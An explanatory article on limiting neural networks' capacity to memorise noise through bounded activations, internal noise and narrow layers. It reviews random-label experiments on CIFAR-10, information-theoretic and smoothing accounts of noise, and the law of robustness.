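# Limiting a neural network's capacity to memorise noise: bounded activations, internal noise and bottlenecks, and their effect on robustness

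## What it means for a network to memorise noise, and three ways to limit it

A capacity constraint is a change to an artificial neural network that limits how much arbitrary data it can fit. Interest in such constraints grew after experiments in 2016 showed that ordinary image-recognition networks could learn to sort 50,000 patternless images into arbitrary classes. People cannot do this, which is evidence against the networks as models of human sight, a role in which many vision scientists use them. In *Adding biological constraints to deep neural networks reduces their capacity to learn*, Tsvetkov, Malhotra and colleagues (2020) tried to remove this difference with three changes loosely based on biology: an upper limit on each unit's output, random noise inside the network, and a very narrow early layer. In *The role of capacity constraints in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tsvetkov,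 Malhotra and colleagues (2023) also tested people, and concluded that internal noise was the most effective of the three constraints and that recognition of altered images hardly improved.

### Image classifiers and CIFAR-10

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, computes a score for each class on a fixed list, and outputs the class with the highest score. It computes these scores through a series of layers, each made of many units. A unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed function called the activation function. The output is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer.

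Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its inputs from a small patch of the layer below. Each filter is a set of weights that the layer applies at every position in the image, producing a map of activations called a channel. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), and a first layer with 96 filters outputs 96 channels.

Training usually sets a network's weights by stochastic gradient descent. This procedure takes a small batch of labelled images, measures how far the network's scores are from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over the whole training set many times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Training accuracy is the share of the training images that the network then classifies correctly. Test accuracy is the share it classifies correctly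 among images not used in training, and only test accuracy shows whether the network has learned anything that applies to new images.

Nearly all the experiments use CIFAR-10, a small collection of photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They are divided equally among ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), so chance-level accuracy is 10%.

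### Training on data without a pattern

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, then trained them again on a copy in which they had replaced every label with one picked at random. One photograph of a dog might be labelled a ship and another a frog. Each image kept the same random label throughout training. Training neither stalled nor slowed down badly, even though the labels had no relation to the images and the experimenters left the learning rate and all other settings unchanged.

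| Network | Weights (millions) | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional, deep) | 1.65 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small Alexnet (convolutional, shallower) | 1.39 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three plain layers of 512 units | 1.74 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One plain layer of 512 units | 1.21 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

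These figures come from training without regularisation (changes to training that aim to reduce overfitting). Some common regularisers had little or no effect on the fit to random labels, though not in every network. The result also held on ImageNet, a much larger collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A bigger Inception network, with no retuning, reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, where chance is 0.1%.

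Next the experimenters shuffled the pixels of each image into its own random order. In another version, they drew every pixel value from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and variance of the real data. The convolutional network still reached zero training error in both cases. Zhang and colleagues call only the shuffled version "random pixels", but here the term always means the Gaussian version, which Tsvetkov and colleagues used.

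Fitting random labels took surprisingly little extra training. Zhang and colleagues put the increase at "a small constant factor" over the time needed for the true labels, and Tsvetkov and colleagues describe it as a single-digit multiple. Training error hardly falls at first, because the corrections from different images change the weights in unrelated directions. After several passes through the data, the network begins to fit the labels and then converges fast. When the experimenters randomised only some of the labels, the network still fitted the training set perfectly at every level of randomisation. As they randomised more labels, training took longer and test error rose towards 90%, the error rate of guessing.

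### Why a perfect score here means memorisation

Any rule for sorting pictures that someone fixes before seeing the random labels will agree with about 5,000 of the 50,000 labels, give or take about 70. To match all 50,000, a rule must contain the labels themselves, which amount to roughly 166,000 bits of information (50,000 times the base-two logarithm of ten) and have no pattern that would let them be compressed. The network can only have acquired them one by one from the training examples. Its chance-level test accuracy is consistent with this, because what it stored about one image doesn't help it classify another.

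*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines memorisation informally, as whatever networks do when they train on noise. The intuition is that a memorising method makes no use of patterns shared between examples. The paper's standard example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training set and labels a new image according to the stored images closest to it.

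A mathematical construction by Zhang and colleagues shows how little machinery such storage needs. They prove that a network with a single hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels whatever on n different examples, each described by d numbers. The proof works in three steps:

1. Choose a direction along which no two examples coincide, so that each example becomes a single number, and put these numbers in ascending order.
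2. Give the layer n units, the first with a threshold just below the lowest number and each later one with a threshold between two neighbouring numbers. A unit outputs zero for every example below its threshold. The first example therefore activates only the first unit, the second example activates the first two units, and so on.
3. Set the output weights in order. The first makes the first example come out right. The second corrects the second example and cannot disturb the first, for which that unit is silent. The process continues to the end of the list.

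For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, this comes to about 102,000 weights. Their networks had more than ten times as many. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that stochastic gradient descent would find them. The evidence that it can comes from the training runs.

The distinction matters for the word capacity. Arpit and colleagues separate representational capacity, meaning everything a network could compute under some choice of weights, from effective capacity, which covers only what a given training procedure can reach. In their notation a learning algorithm A, which includes both the network and the way of training it, has the effective capacity

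EC(A) = { h : there is a dataset D such that h belongs to A(D) }

where h is a rule that assigns classes to images and A(D) is the set of rules that the algorithm can arrive at from the dataset D. Nobody can list this set for a real network. The practical substitute is to ask how much random data the network can fit under a given training procedure, and "capacity" has that sense in what follows. It is a property of the network and its training together. Adding units raises it, and so does training for longer.

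A network has to memorise to fit either random labels or random pixels, but the two tasks differ. With random labels, the images are still photographs. Two pictures of white horses on grass may look much alike but carry different labels, and the network has to tell them apart. Images made of random pixels are all about equally far from one another, so no two are very similar. In 3,072 dimensions (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), the distance between two independently drawn Gaussian images typically differs from the average distance by only about 1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this wider separation may be why their networks started to fit random pixels sooner than random labels.

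Arpit and colleagues found a second difference when they trained a simple network for one epoch from 100 different random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, it classified some examples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time. On random pixels, the variation between examples was no larger than chance would produce, so no example was easier than any other. When photographs were given random labels, the variation fell between these two and was larger than chance would produce. The network was evidently still using visual features that the photographs share, even though those features didn't predict the labels. A change that stops a network from fitting random pixels may therefore leave it able to fit random labels, or the reverse.

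### Three different things called noise

The literature uses "noise" for at least three things, and experiments often combine two of them. Random data is a training set in which images have no relation to their classes, because either the labels or the pixels are random. Internal noise consists of random values that the experimenter adds to the activations of hidden units, the units between input and output, while the images stay clean. Image noise is a random change to the pixels of a picture that remains recognisable, such as salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. A typical experiment trains a network with internal noise on clean photographs and then tests it on photographs with image noise. Success on this test would be somewhat surprising, because the training photographs contained no image noise.

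### The three constraints

The first constraint is a bounded activation function. Modern networks mostly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative total and passes a positive one through unchanged:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Its output can grow as large as the computer's number format allows. The sigmoid, common in older networks, squeezes any total into the range between 0 and 1:

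sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Real neurons also have a maximum firing rate, because after each spike (a brief electrical pulse) a cell needs a short recovery time before it can fire again. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded from the guinea pig retina while showing it films of natural scenes. The most vigorous cells peaked at more than 300 spikes per second, and within a burst their firing came close to the limit set by that recovery time. This supports bounding activations but gives little reason to choose the sigmoid in particular. Tsvetkov and colleagues acknowledge a continuing debate over which of the two functions is more lifelike and base their argument only on the limited range.

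Internal noise is the second constraint. If f is the activation function and x the unit's total input, the unit passes on

a = f(x) + ε, where ε is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

with a fresh draw for each unit every time an image comes through. The experimenter sets the strength of the noise through σ. In the networks of Tsvetkov and colleagues, every layer except the output layer receives it. The biological counterpart is that a neuron rarely responds twice in the same way to the same stimulus, mostly because the amount of chemical transmitter released at its synapses varies a little. Koch and colleagues repeated each film 60 to 100 times, and the timing of spikes still scattered by about 15 milliseconds from one showing to the next in the steadiest cell type and by about 40 in the least steady.

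The third constraint, the bottleneck, is an early layer with very few channels, through which all the image information that reaches later layers must pass. Tsvetkov and colleagues cut the first layer of their Inception network from 96 channels to 2, fewer than the three colour values that describe a pixel in the original image. They took the idea from earlier simulations of the eye. In *Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code*, Lindsey, Ganguli and Deny (2018) had narrowed the early layers of a network because the optic nerve has room for only a limited number of fibres. They found that the network's units came to respond in opposite ways to a spot and its surround, as cells in the retina do.

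The anatomy supports this analogy fairly well, except at the fovea, the small central region of the retina that people use for fine detail. *Mitochondrial Retinopathies* reports about 100 million rods and 3 million cones per retina, the two kinds of light-sensitive cell, but only 1.2 million ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Koch and colleagues estimate that the human optic nerve carries data at roughly the rate of an Ethernet connection. But this narrowing occurs in the peripheral retina, away from the centre of gaze. *Reconciling Color Vision Models With Midget Ganglion Cell Receptive Fields* gives a ratio of about three ganglion cells to each cone at the fovea, so the pathway widens there. A network that compresses every part of the image equally therefore resembles peripheral vision more than the foveal vision people use to recognise objects.

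### Two hopes

One of researchers' two hopes for these constraints was that a constrained network would fail where people fail. Tsvetkov and colleagues hold that a serious model of biological vision should succeed at the tasks people and animals can do and fail at those they cannot do. Failure alone proves little, since enough internal noise will stop a network from learning anything. The test is whether accuracy on random data collapses while accuracy on real photographs stays about the same.

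The other hope is that constrained networks will recognise degraded images better. If a network lacks the capacity to store the peculiarities of individual pictures, the argument goes, it must rely on features that the members of a class share, and these should survive a little noise or blur. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that an unconstrained network uses its spare capacity to store peculiarities when it trains on ordinary photographs.

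Arpit and colleagues found some reason to doubt that. They trained a very small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and measured how strongly each training example influenced the network's later errors. On random data, nearly every example had a large influence, as expected if the network had to store each one separately. On the real digits, only a few did. If larger networks behave the same way on photographs, a constraint may remove an ability they barely use and leave the features they rely on for real images largely unchanged.

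## Theory: how much information a bounded, noisy or narrow layer can pass on

To fit random data, a network has to tell every training image apart from the others. Each of the three constraints should make this harder by reducing how much information a layer passes on about the image, a reduction that can be measured with information theory, the mathematics of communication. By this measure, each constraint is incomplete on its own, and even with all three, a layer can still pass on far more information than memorisation needs.

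### A layer as a communication channel

In information theory, a channel is anything that takes in a signal and puts out a version of it, usually with random errors. A telephone line is a channel, and so is a hidden layer, which takes in an image and puts out activations. This is a different meaning from the one in "a layer with 96 channels". The mutual information I(X;T) between the image X and the activations T is the average number of bits by which the activations narrow down which image came in. Each bit halves the possibilities, so telling 50,000 images apart takes log2(50,000), or about 15.6 bits.

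For a single unit with Gaussian internal noise, the mutual information cannot exceed

C = ½ log2(1 + P/σ²) bits

where P is the variance of the unit's noise-free activation from image to image and σ² is the variance of the noise. C is the channel capacity. "Capacity" has several other meanings in work on neural networks, as Pereg (2026), in *Information Theoretic Perspective on Representation Learning*, points out. Channel capacity concerns what gets through for one image, while capacity on its own still means how much arbitrary data a network can fit.

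In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain the mutual information intuitively as roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of activations that remain distinguishable under the noise. Stronger noise leaves fewer distinguishable groups.

A sigmoid unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25, which it reaches when the unit outputs 0 for half the images and 1 for the other half. With σ = 0.1, P/σ² is 25 and the unit passes on at most ½ log2(26), or about 2.35 bits. With σ = 0.04, the ratio is 156.25 and the limit is about 3.65 bits. Both limits are loose, because a unit with the maximum variance outputs only 0 or 1 and so can't convey more than one bit, however weak the noise. If the outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead, the variance is only 1/12, and the limit at σ = 0.1 falls to about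 1.61 bits.

When each unit has its own independent noise, the limit for a layer is the sum of the limits for its units. At 2.35 bits per sigmoid unit, a layer must have at least seven units to carry the 15.6 bits needed to tell 50,000 images apart, and most layers have hundreds or thousands.

Recognising a class takes much less information than identifying an image, so moderate noise should do little harm to ordinary classification. Goldfeld and colleagues tested this on the MNIST handwritten digits, using small convolutional networks with tanh units and noise added to every hidden layer. Without noise, the networks misclassified 50 validation digits on average. They made 50 errors at σ = 0.05, 51 at σ = 0.1, 86 at σ = 0.2 and about 2,200 at σ = 0.5. Tanh outputs range from −1 to 1, twice the width of the sigmoid range, so noise of 0.2 on a tanh unit is equivalent to noise of 0.1 on a sigmoid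 unit, with the same limit of 2.35 bits. At σ = 0.5, where errors rose sharply, the limit is about 1.16 bits per tanh unit.

### What each constraint leaves open on its own

Without noise, a bounded activation function hardly restricts information. As the noise level σ goes to zero, the channel capacity goes to infinity. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so different inputs always give different outputs, even if the outputs differ only in a distant decimal place. Goldfeld and colleagues point out that a noise-free network with such units keeps all the information about which training image it received, for almost all choices of weights. This holds even if later layers have fewer units, because arbitrarily small differences in the activations can carry the information.

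Computers round numbers, but very finely. Pereg estimates that about 2^31 different values of the standard 32-bit type lie between −1 and 1. Half of them lie between 0 and 1, so a single sigmoid unit could in principle carry about 30 bits, almost twice the number needed to distinguish 50,000 images. A later layer would need very large weights to use such fine differences. The bound on the activation doesn't rule out such weights, though gradient descent may never find them.

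Adding noise without bounding the activations has the opposite weakness, because the activations can grow until the noise has little effect. Suppose training multiplies all the weights into a ReLU unit by ten. The activation grows tenfold and its power P a hundredfold, while the noise variance σ² stays fixed. If the original signal was already well above the noise, the unit can now pass on about 3.3 more bits. The next layer can then divide its own weights by ten, so that the network computes the same function as before with a tenth of the effective noise.

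Goldfeld and colleagues saw activations spread in this way in a small ReLU network with internal noise. Inputs that produced zero activation clustered together, which reduced the information the layer passed on, but the positive activations moved apart without limit and made up for the loss. A sigmoid prevents this unlimited spread because its activations cannot exceed 1. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, partly prevents it.

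The bottleneck reduces the number of activations but not their precision. Two channels on a 28 × 28 map hold 1,568 numbers, or 50,176 bits at 32 bits each. The cropped colour image takes up only 18,816 bits (784 pixels, three colours, 8 bits per colour), so the two channels have room for an exact copy. However, a convolutional layer computes weighted sums, and later layers can't easily recover three colour values from two such sums. A bottleneck therefore restricts which information is easy to use much more than it restricts the total.

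Simple multiplication gives the limits for several versions of a first layer on a 28 × 28 map:

| First layer | Units | Most bits per image |
|---|---|---|
| 96 channels, 32-bit numbers, no noise | 75,264 | 2,408,448 |
| 96 channels, sigmoid, σ = 0.1 | 75,264 | about 177,000 |
| 2 channels, 32-bit numbers, no noise | 1,568 | 50,176 |
| 2 channels, sigmoid, σ = 0.1 | 1,568 | about 3,700 |

Combining the constraints lowers the limit by a factor of about 650, to 3,700 bits, which is still more than 200 times the 15.6 bits needed to identify an image. Real layers carry much less than these limits, partly because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar and the activations repeat one another. Still, it seems unlikely that a constrained network fails on random data because its first layer can't pass on enough bits. More plausibly, noise makes small differences between images unreliable,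 so the network can't easily learn from them. Noise during training also penalises functions that change abruptly.

### Information about one image and information about the whole training set

The bits discussed so far describe one image at a time. The activations carry them while the network processes that image, then take on new values for the next one. Anything the network has memorised must be in its weights, which stay the same from image to image. The 166,000 bits in 50,000 random labels aren't much for a modern network. The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained has 1.65 million weights, so the labels come to a tenth of a bit per weight.

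A network can memorise random labels for a whole training set even if its last hidden layer passes on very little information. If earlier layers have already identified the image and looked up its label, the last hidden layer needs to carry only that label, which takes log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, when there are ten classes. A narrow, noisy layer can carry that much, so the network can still get a perfect score on the training set. This is a good reason to place a bottleneck early, because a layer before the lookup has to pass on enough detail to distinguish all the images.

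The three constraints limit the activations, so any effect on what the weights memorise is indirect. The weights can store a label for a particular image only if the activations reliably distinguish that image from the rest. Internal noise combined with a bounded activation function limits the information in the activations, while a bottleneck limits the number of activations in one early layer. The bottleneck also removes the weights of the missing filters and those that would have been applied to their output, but the later layers keep their weights.

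Theorists have tied both kinds of information to generalisation, which is how well a network's performance on its training data carries over to new data. Vera, Piantanida and Rey Vega (2018), in *The Role of Information Complexity and Randomization in Representation Learning*, proved an upper bound on the gap between training and test loss. The bound grows with the mutual information between images and activations. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this information and the gap changed in similar ways as they varied the noise. They don't claim that the bound is tight. Others, including Xu and Raginsky (2017), derived bounds from the information that the weights contain about the training set. This information is more closely related to memorisation, but it is harder to calculate.

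### Noise on the weights as a direct limit

A method that does limit the information in the weights is to add noise to them instead of to the activations. In *Gaussian Mean Field Regularizes by Limiting Learned Information*, Kunze, Kirsch and colleagues (2019) analysed networks that use a freshly perturbed copy of their weights during training. They showed that the information the learned weights θ hold about the training data D obeys

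I(D;θ) ≤ (K/2) log2(1 + σp²/σ²) bits

where K is the number of weights, σ² is the variance of the noise on each weight, and σp² is the variance of the prior, a Gaussian distribution centred on zero that describes how large the weights should be. In practice the prior takes the form of weight decay. The proof treats the weights as a message that passes through a Gaussian channel:

1. The likelihood of the data depends only on the noisy copy of the weights.
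2. The clean weights therefore can't share more information with the data than they share with the noisy copy.
3. The formula for a Gaussian channel, applied to each weight and added up, limits what the clean weights and the noisy copy share.

The prior does the job that the sigmoid does for activations. Without it, the weights could grow until the noise no longer mattered.

By the formula, σ would have to be about 2.6 times σp to rule out memorising random labels, because only then does the limit for 1.65 million weights fall below 166,000 bits. That is a lot of noise. Weaker noise might be enough in practice, since a network need not come close to its limit, but Kunze and colleagues didn't train on random labels, so their experiments don't show whether it would be.

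To test the effect on overfitting, they trained a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied the limit per weight by changing the noise. As the limit fell, the network fit the training images less well and the test images better, until it fit both equally well. Below that point, the noise was too great for good predictions.

Kunze and colleagues' second set of experiments is more relevant to bottlenecks. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few noisy numbers and then reconstructs it, on only 200 MNIST digits. Theirs compressed each image into two numbers, a far tighter bottleneck than two whole channels. The network still overfitted when the limit on its weights was high, and performed best at an intermediate limit. The narrow, noisy layer evidently didn't stop the weights from storing peculiarities of the training set.

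The theory explains only part of these results. Larger networks overfitted only at a higher total limit, so the noise per weight mattered more than the total number of bits. Strong weight noise still helped without the prior, even though the formula then gives no finite limit. The argument that limiting information improves generalisation also relies on exact Bayesian inference, which the training procedure only approximates.

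### The information bottleneck objective

The constraints discussed so far remove information indiscriminately. Ideally a layer would discard the background of a photograph and keep whatever identifies the dog. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned this aim into a quantity to minimise:

L = I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

X is the input, T is its compressed representation, and Y is whatever the representation should predict, such as the class. The first term penalises information about X, the second rewards information about Y, and β sets the weight of the second relative to the first. At β = 0 the best solution maps every input to the same point, and as β grows without limit the representation becomes arbitrarily detailed. A wide layer can satisfy this objective if its activations carry little information, so the "bottleneck" does not have to be a layer with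 few units.

In a large network, neither term is easy to calculate. Alemi and colleagues (2017) therefore introduced a variational form, which replaces the exact terms with bounds that gradient descent can work with. For each image, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every unit in the chosen layer, and then draws the activation at random from that Gaussian distribution. The loss is the usual classification error plus a penalty for each unit. If the reference distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the penalty is proportional to

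½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Raising μ to drown out the noise increases the penalty, and so does shrinking s towards zero. The network can still send a strong signal, but only where the gain in accuracy is worth the cost. Internal noise of fixed strength has no such mechanism, and relies on a bounded activation function to stop the signal from growing. The method is still in use: *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a penalty of this kind to networks that predict human-readable concepts before they predict a class.

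Measured on the training set, the objective gives a network that has memorised random labels the same score as one that has compressed correctly labelled photographs ideally. If the network has memorised its training set, a layer that contains only the label carries 3.3 bits about the image and 3.3 bits about the class, whether the labels are random or correct. Kunze and colleagues make a related objection, that methods of this kind do not limit the information in the weights and leave the network free to overfit.

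### The dispute over whether ordinary networks compress

A constraint would add less if ordinary training already removed irrelevant information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that it does. In their experiments, the hidden layers first gained information about both the input and the class, then lost information about the input over a long second phase. They proposed that this compression explains why deep networks generalise well, and that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes it.

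Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment and disputed all of these claims. They found the same compression phase with tanh units, but with ReLU units the information about the input kept rising. The difference came from how information was measured. In a network without noise the true mutual information is generally infinite, so the original study had sorted each activation into one of 30 bins and calculated the information from the bins. As the weights grow, a tanh unit's output is close to −1 or 1 for nearly all inputs, so its activations fall into two bins, which carry about one bit. A ReLU unit outputs zero for half its inputs, and its outputs for the other half spread over more and more bins.

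Experiments by Saxe and colleagues also contradicted the other claims. Compression still appeared when they computed every update from the full training set, which removes the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Some tanh networks compressed but still overfitted, and some linear networks generalised well without compressing. One result supports the intuition behind the theory. When 70 of 100 inputs were irrelevant to the task, a linear network lost information about those 70 during training, even though its total information about the input didn't fall.

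In noise-free networks, the binned measurements reflect how closely images of the same class cluster together in a layer. Goldfeld and colleagues built noise into their networks, which makes the mutual information finite and meaningful, and found that it fell when this clustering occurred. But clustering didn't guarantee better results. A noisy tanh network that compressed reached 97% test accuracy. With its weights constrained so that fewer units saturated, it barely compressed and reached 98%.

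Later work has found compression in some cases but has not restored the original claim. Gabrié and colleagues (2019) found that ReLU networks can compress when the input mixes relevant and irrelevant information, according to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the objective and reports clear compression phases where the standard version shows none. This may be a better theory, but it also means that whether a network counts as compressing depends on the definition used.

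Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoid the problem of infinite information by using units that output only 0 or 1. They found that with 10,000 images, the standard estimate of information is reliable only for layers of up to about ten binary units. In wider layers, nearly every image produces a different pattern of outputs, so the estimate levels off at the logarithm of the number of images, whatever the true value is. This casts doubt on many earlier measurements, including some on binary networks.

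Nothnagel and Geiger then trained 375 networks and measured only the layers narrow enough for the estimate, apart from two slightly wider ones. Most lost at least a quarter of their peak information about the input by the end of training, but this compression was not consistently related to accuracy. Among three groups of networks trained on CIFAR-10, less information went with higher accuracy in one (a rank correlation of −0.64) and with lower accuracy in another (0.49), and the third showed no significant relation. Their explanation is that a layer can lose the same number of bits by discarding irrelevant detail or by discarding what it needs to recognise the class.

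## Theory: how noise during training smooths the learned function

The limits on information are too loose to explain why noise would stop a network from memorising. A second theory is that noise smooths the function the network learns. When noise shifts an input slightly on every pass, the network can reach a low error only if its output stays nearly constant across the neighbourhood of that input. This favours smooth functions, whereas a network that has memorised random labels usually computes a very uneven one.

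### Noise on the input as a penalty on slopes

Training with a little noise on the inputs has almost the same effect as training without noise but with a penalty for steep slopes, as Bishop showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). The argument is easiest to follow for a network with one input x, one output y(x) and a target value t for that output. The noise ξ is a random number with mean 0 and variance η², and the error on one noisy example is ½(y(x + ξ) − t)².

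1. For small noise, y(x + ξ) is close to y + ξy′ + ½ξ²y″, where y′ is the slope of the function at x and y″ is its curvature.
2. Put this into the error and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξ vanish, because positive and negative draws cancel, and ξ² averages to η². This leaves ½(y − t)² + ½η²[(y′)² + (y − t)y″].
3. Near the best fit, the output is already close to the average target for that input, so y − t averages to almost zero and the curvature term drops out. (Bishop prints this term with an extra factor of one half, which makes no difference to the result.)

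The total is the ordinary error plus a penalty of ½η²(y′)², so doubling the noise quadruples the penalty. In a network with many inputs and outputs, (y′)² becomes the sum of the squared slopes of every output with respect to every input.

The derivation assumes small noise, a large dataset and a network flexible enough to reach the average target. The penalty depends only on the slopes at the training points, so a function can memorise the training data without penalty if it is flat at each point and jumps steeply in between. Training with real noise penalises such jumps only if the noise is strong enough to carry an input across one.

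### Close points and broad clusters

Suppose two training points lie 0.1 apart, with targets 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. A straight line through both points has a slope of 10, so the noise gives it an expected loss of ½ × 0.0025 × 100 = 0.125. A flat line that outputs 0.5 everywhere has the same loss, ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. The straight line with the lowest loss has a slope of 5 and outputs 0.25 and 0.75 at the two points.

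If the points are instead 1 apart, like the centres of two broad clusters, the line through both has a slope of 1 and a penalty of only 0.00125. The best line outputs 0.005 and 0.995 at the two points, so the noise hardly affects the fit.

With many training points, adding noise to the inputs in effect trains the network on the original target function blurred by the noise distribution, as Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) describe in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*. A noisy input could have come from any nearby training point, so the output with the lowest error is the average of those points' targets, weighted by how likely each point is to be the source.

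In a long row of points 0.1 apart whose targets alternate between 0 and 1, noise of 0.05 makes the best output at a point with target 1 about 0.79, which still gives the right class. With noise of 0.1 it is about 0.51, which barely distinguishes the two classes. If every point in a wide stretch has the same target, the same noise changes the best output only near the edges. This is the proposed reason noise should hurt random data more than real data. It also suggests that the network will fail to fit random data fairly suddenly once the noise approaches the spacing of the points.

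Reed and colleagues also point out that training with noise needs many more presentations of the data, because the network has to average over the noise. A noisy network that fails to fit random data after a fixed number of epochs may therefore have needed more training.

### Noise on the activations

The constrained networks receive their noise in the hidden layers, while the training images stay clean. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, carried the expansion through a whole network and found a similar penalty. For squared error it is

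R = ½ Σ σₖ² ‖Jₖ‖²

averaged over the training examples. The sum runs over the layers k that receive noise, σₖ is the standard deviation of the noise in layer k, and ‖Jₖ‖² is the sum of the squared slopes of every output with respect to every activation in that layer. The penalty thus falls on sensitivity to the network's own activations.

In classification, the penalty also weights each squared slope by q(1 − q), where q is the probability the network assigns to the class. The weight is 0.25 at q = 0.5 but below 0.01 at q = 0.99. Most of the penalty therefore comes from training images near a boundary between classes, and the network can reduce it by moving the boundaries away from them. If the network has to separate two similar photographs with different random labels, it has little room to move the boundary away from both.

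The penalty also counts later layers more often, because the slopes for each layer include every layer after it. Camuto and colleagues trained six-layer ReLU networks with 256 units per layer and found that, in those trained with noise, each layer computed a smoother function than the one before. Networks trained without noise did not show this pattern.

The formula leaves out higher-order terms, which could matter when the noise is strong. On CIFAR-10, Camuto and colleagues found that the penalty exceeded these terms at all 250 random starting points they tried, for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and remained larger over the first 100 training steps. On photographs of house numbers, they trained some networks with noise of variance 0.1 and others with the penalty instead, and the test loss followed nearly the same course in both. This is good evidence for the approximation on real data,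 but they didn't test it on random data.

A ReLU network can also reduce the penalty without becoming smoother, through the same rescaling of weights that makes its activations large relative to the noise. Making a layer's activations ten times as large cuts that layer's penalty a hundredfold. A sigmoid prevents this because its output is bounded. The network can't reduce the penalty from noise on the images this way either, because training can't rescale the pixels.

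### Bounds on the capacity of noisy networks

A more formal approach is to count the functions that a noisy network can compute. The covering number is the size of the smallest list of functions such that, on any set of inputs, every function the network can compute is within a small distance of one on the list. To fit every labelling of 50,000 images with ten classes, a network must be able to compute at least 10^50,000 distinguishable functions, so the base-two logarithm of its covering number must be at least 166,000.

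Stacking simple layers can make this number infinite, as Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani showed in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022). In their example, the first layer multiplies its input by a weight w between 0 and 1, and a short list covers all such functions. The second layer is a fixed function, the reciprocal. Their composition, 1/(wx), has no finite cover because the reciprocal magnifies tiny differences between inputs near zero without limit.

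Gaussian noise between the layers solves this problem:

1. If two versions of a layer give activations a distance δ apart, noise of standard deviation σ makes them hard to tell apart. The probability of any event differs between them by at most δ/(2σ).
2. No later layer can increase this difference, whatever its weights.
3. It is therefore possible to cover each layer separately and multiply the covering numbers.

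The logarithm of the resulting bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and only slowly as the noise gets weaker. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the weights. The proof assumes a bounded activation function such as the sigmoid, noise after every layer, and a final output averaged over the noise. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani leave ReLU networks for future work.

This bound is much too loose to rule out memorisation. For a sigmoid network with three hidden layers of 512 units, noise of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives nearly 60 million bits, about 350 times what the random labels require. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani instead used it to compare how many training examples different theories require to guarantee anything about test error. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 10^−240 was enough for it to beat the rival bounds. That value is too small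 for a 32-bit number to represent, so the noise improves the bound without changing what the network learns. Noise of 0.2, which is large enough to affect the network's computation, left both training and test accuracy on the digits almost unchanged.

### The law of robustness

The example of close points applies better to random labels than to random pixels. Two images of random pixels at CIFAR-10's full size typically differ by about 78 times the standard deviation of a single pixel value. Noise would have to push one image 39 standard deviations towards the other to bring it closer to that image than to its starting point, which practically never happens. If noise on the scale of the pixel values stops a network from fitting such images, the reason can't be that the images are too close together.

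A better explanation is that a smooth fit to so many images needs more weights than the network has. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that any function that fits noisy labels more closely than their noise level must satisfy, roughly,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of values that describe each input, and p is the number of adjustable parameters, here the weights. L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input, with inputs scaled to a typical length of about 1. The formula omits logarithms and a factor for how closely the function fits. The theorem requires weights of reasonable size, labels with a truly random component, and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of the input has nearly the same value for almost all inputs.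 High-dimensional Gaussian data satisfy it, so random pixels suit the theorem better than photographs do.

The proof is short in outline:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L and draw random labels of −1 or 1. By isoperimetry, the function is nearly constant, so the chance that it fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²).
2. A network with p weights can compute only about e^p meaningfully different functions, again omitting logarithms.
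3. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

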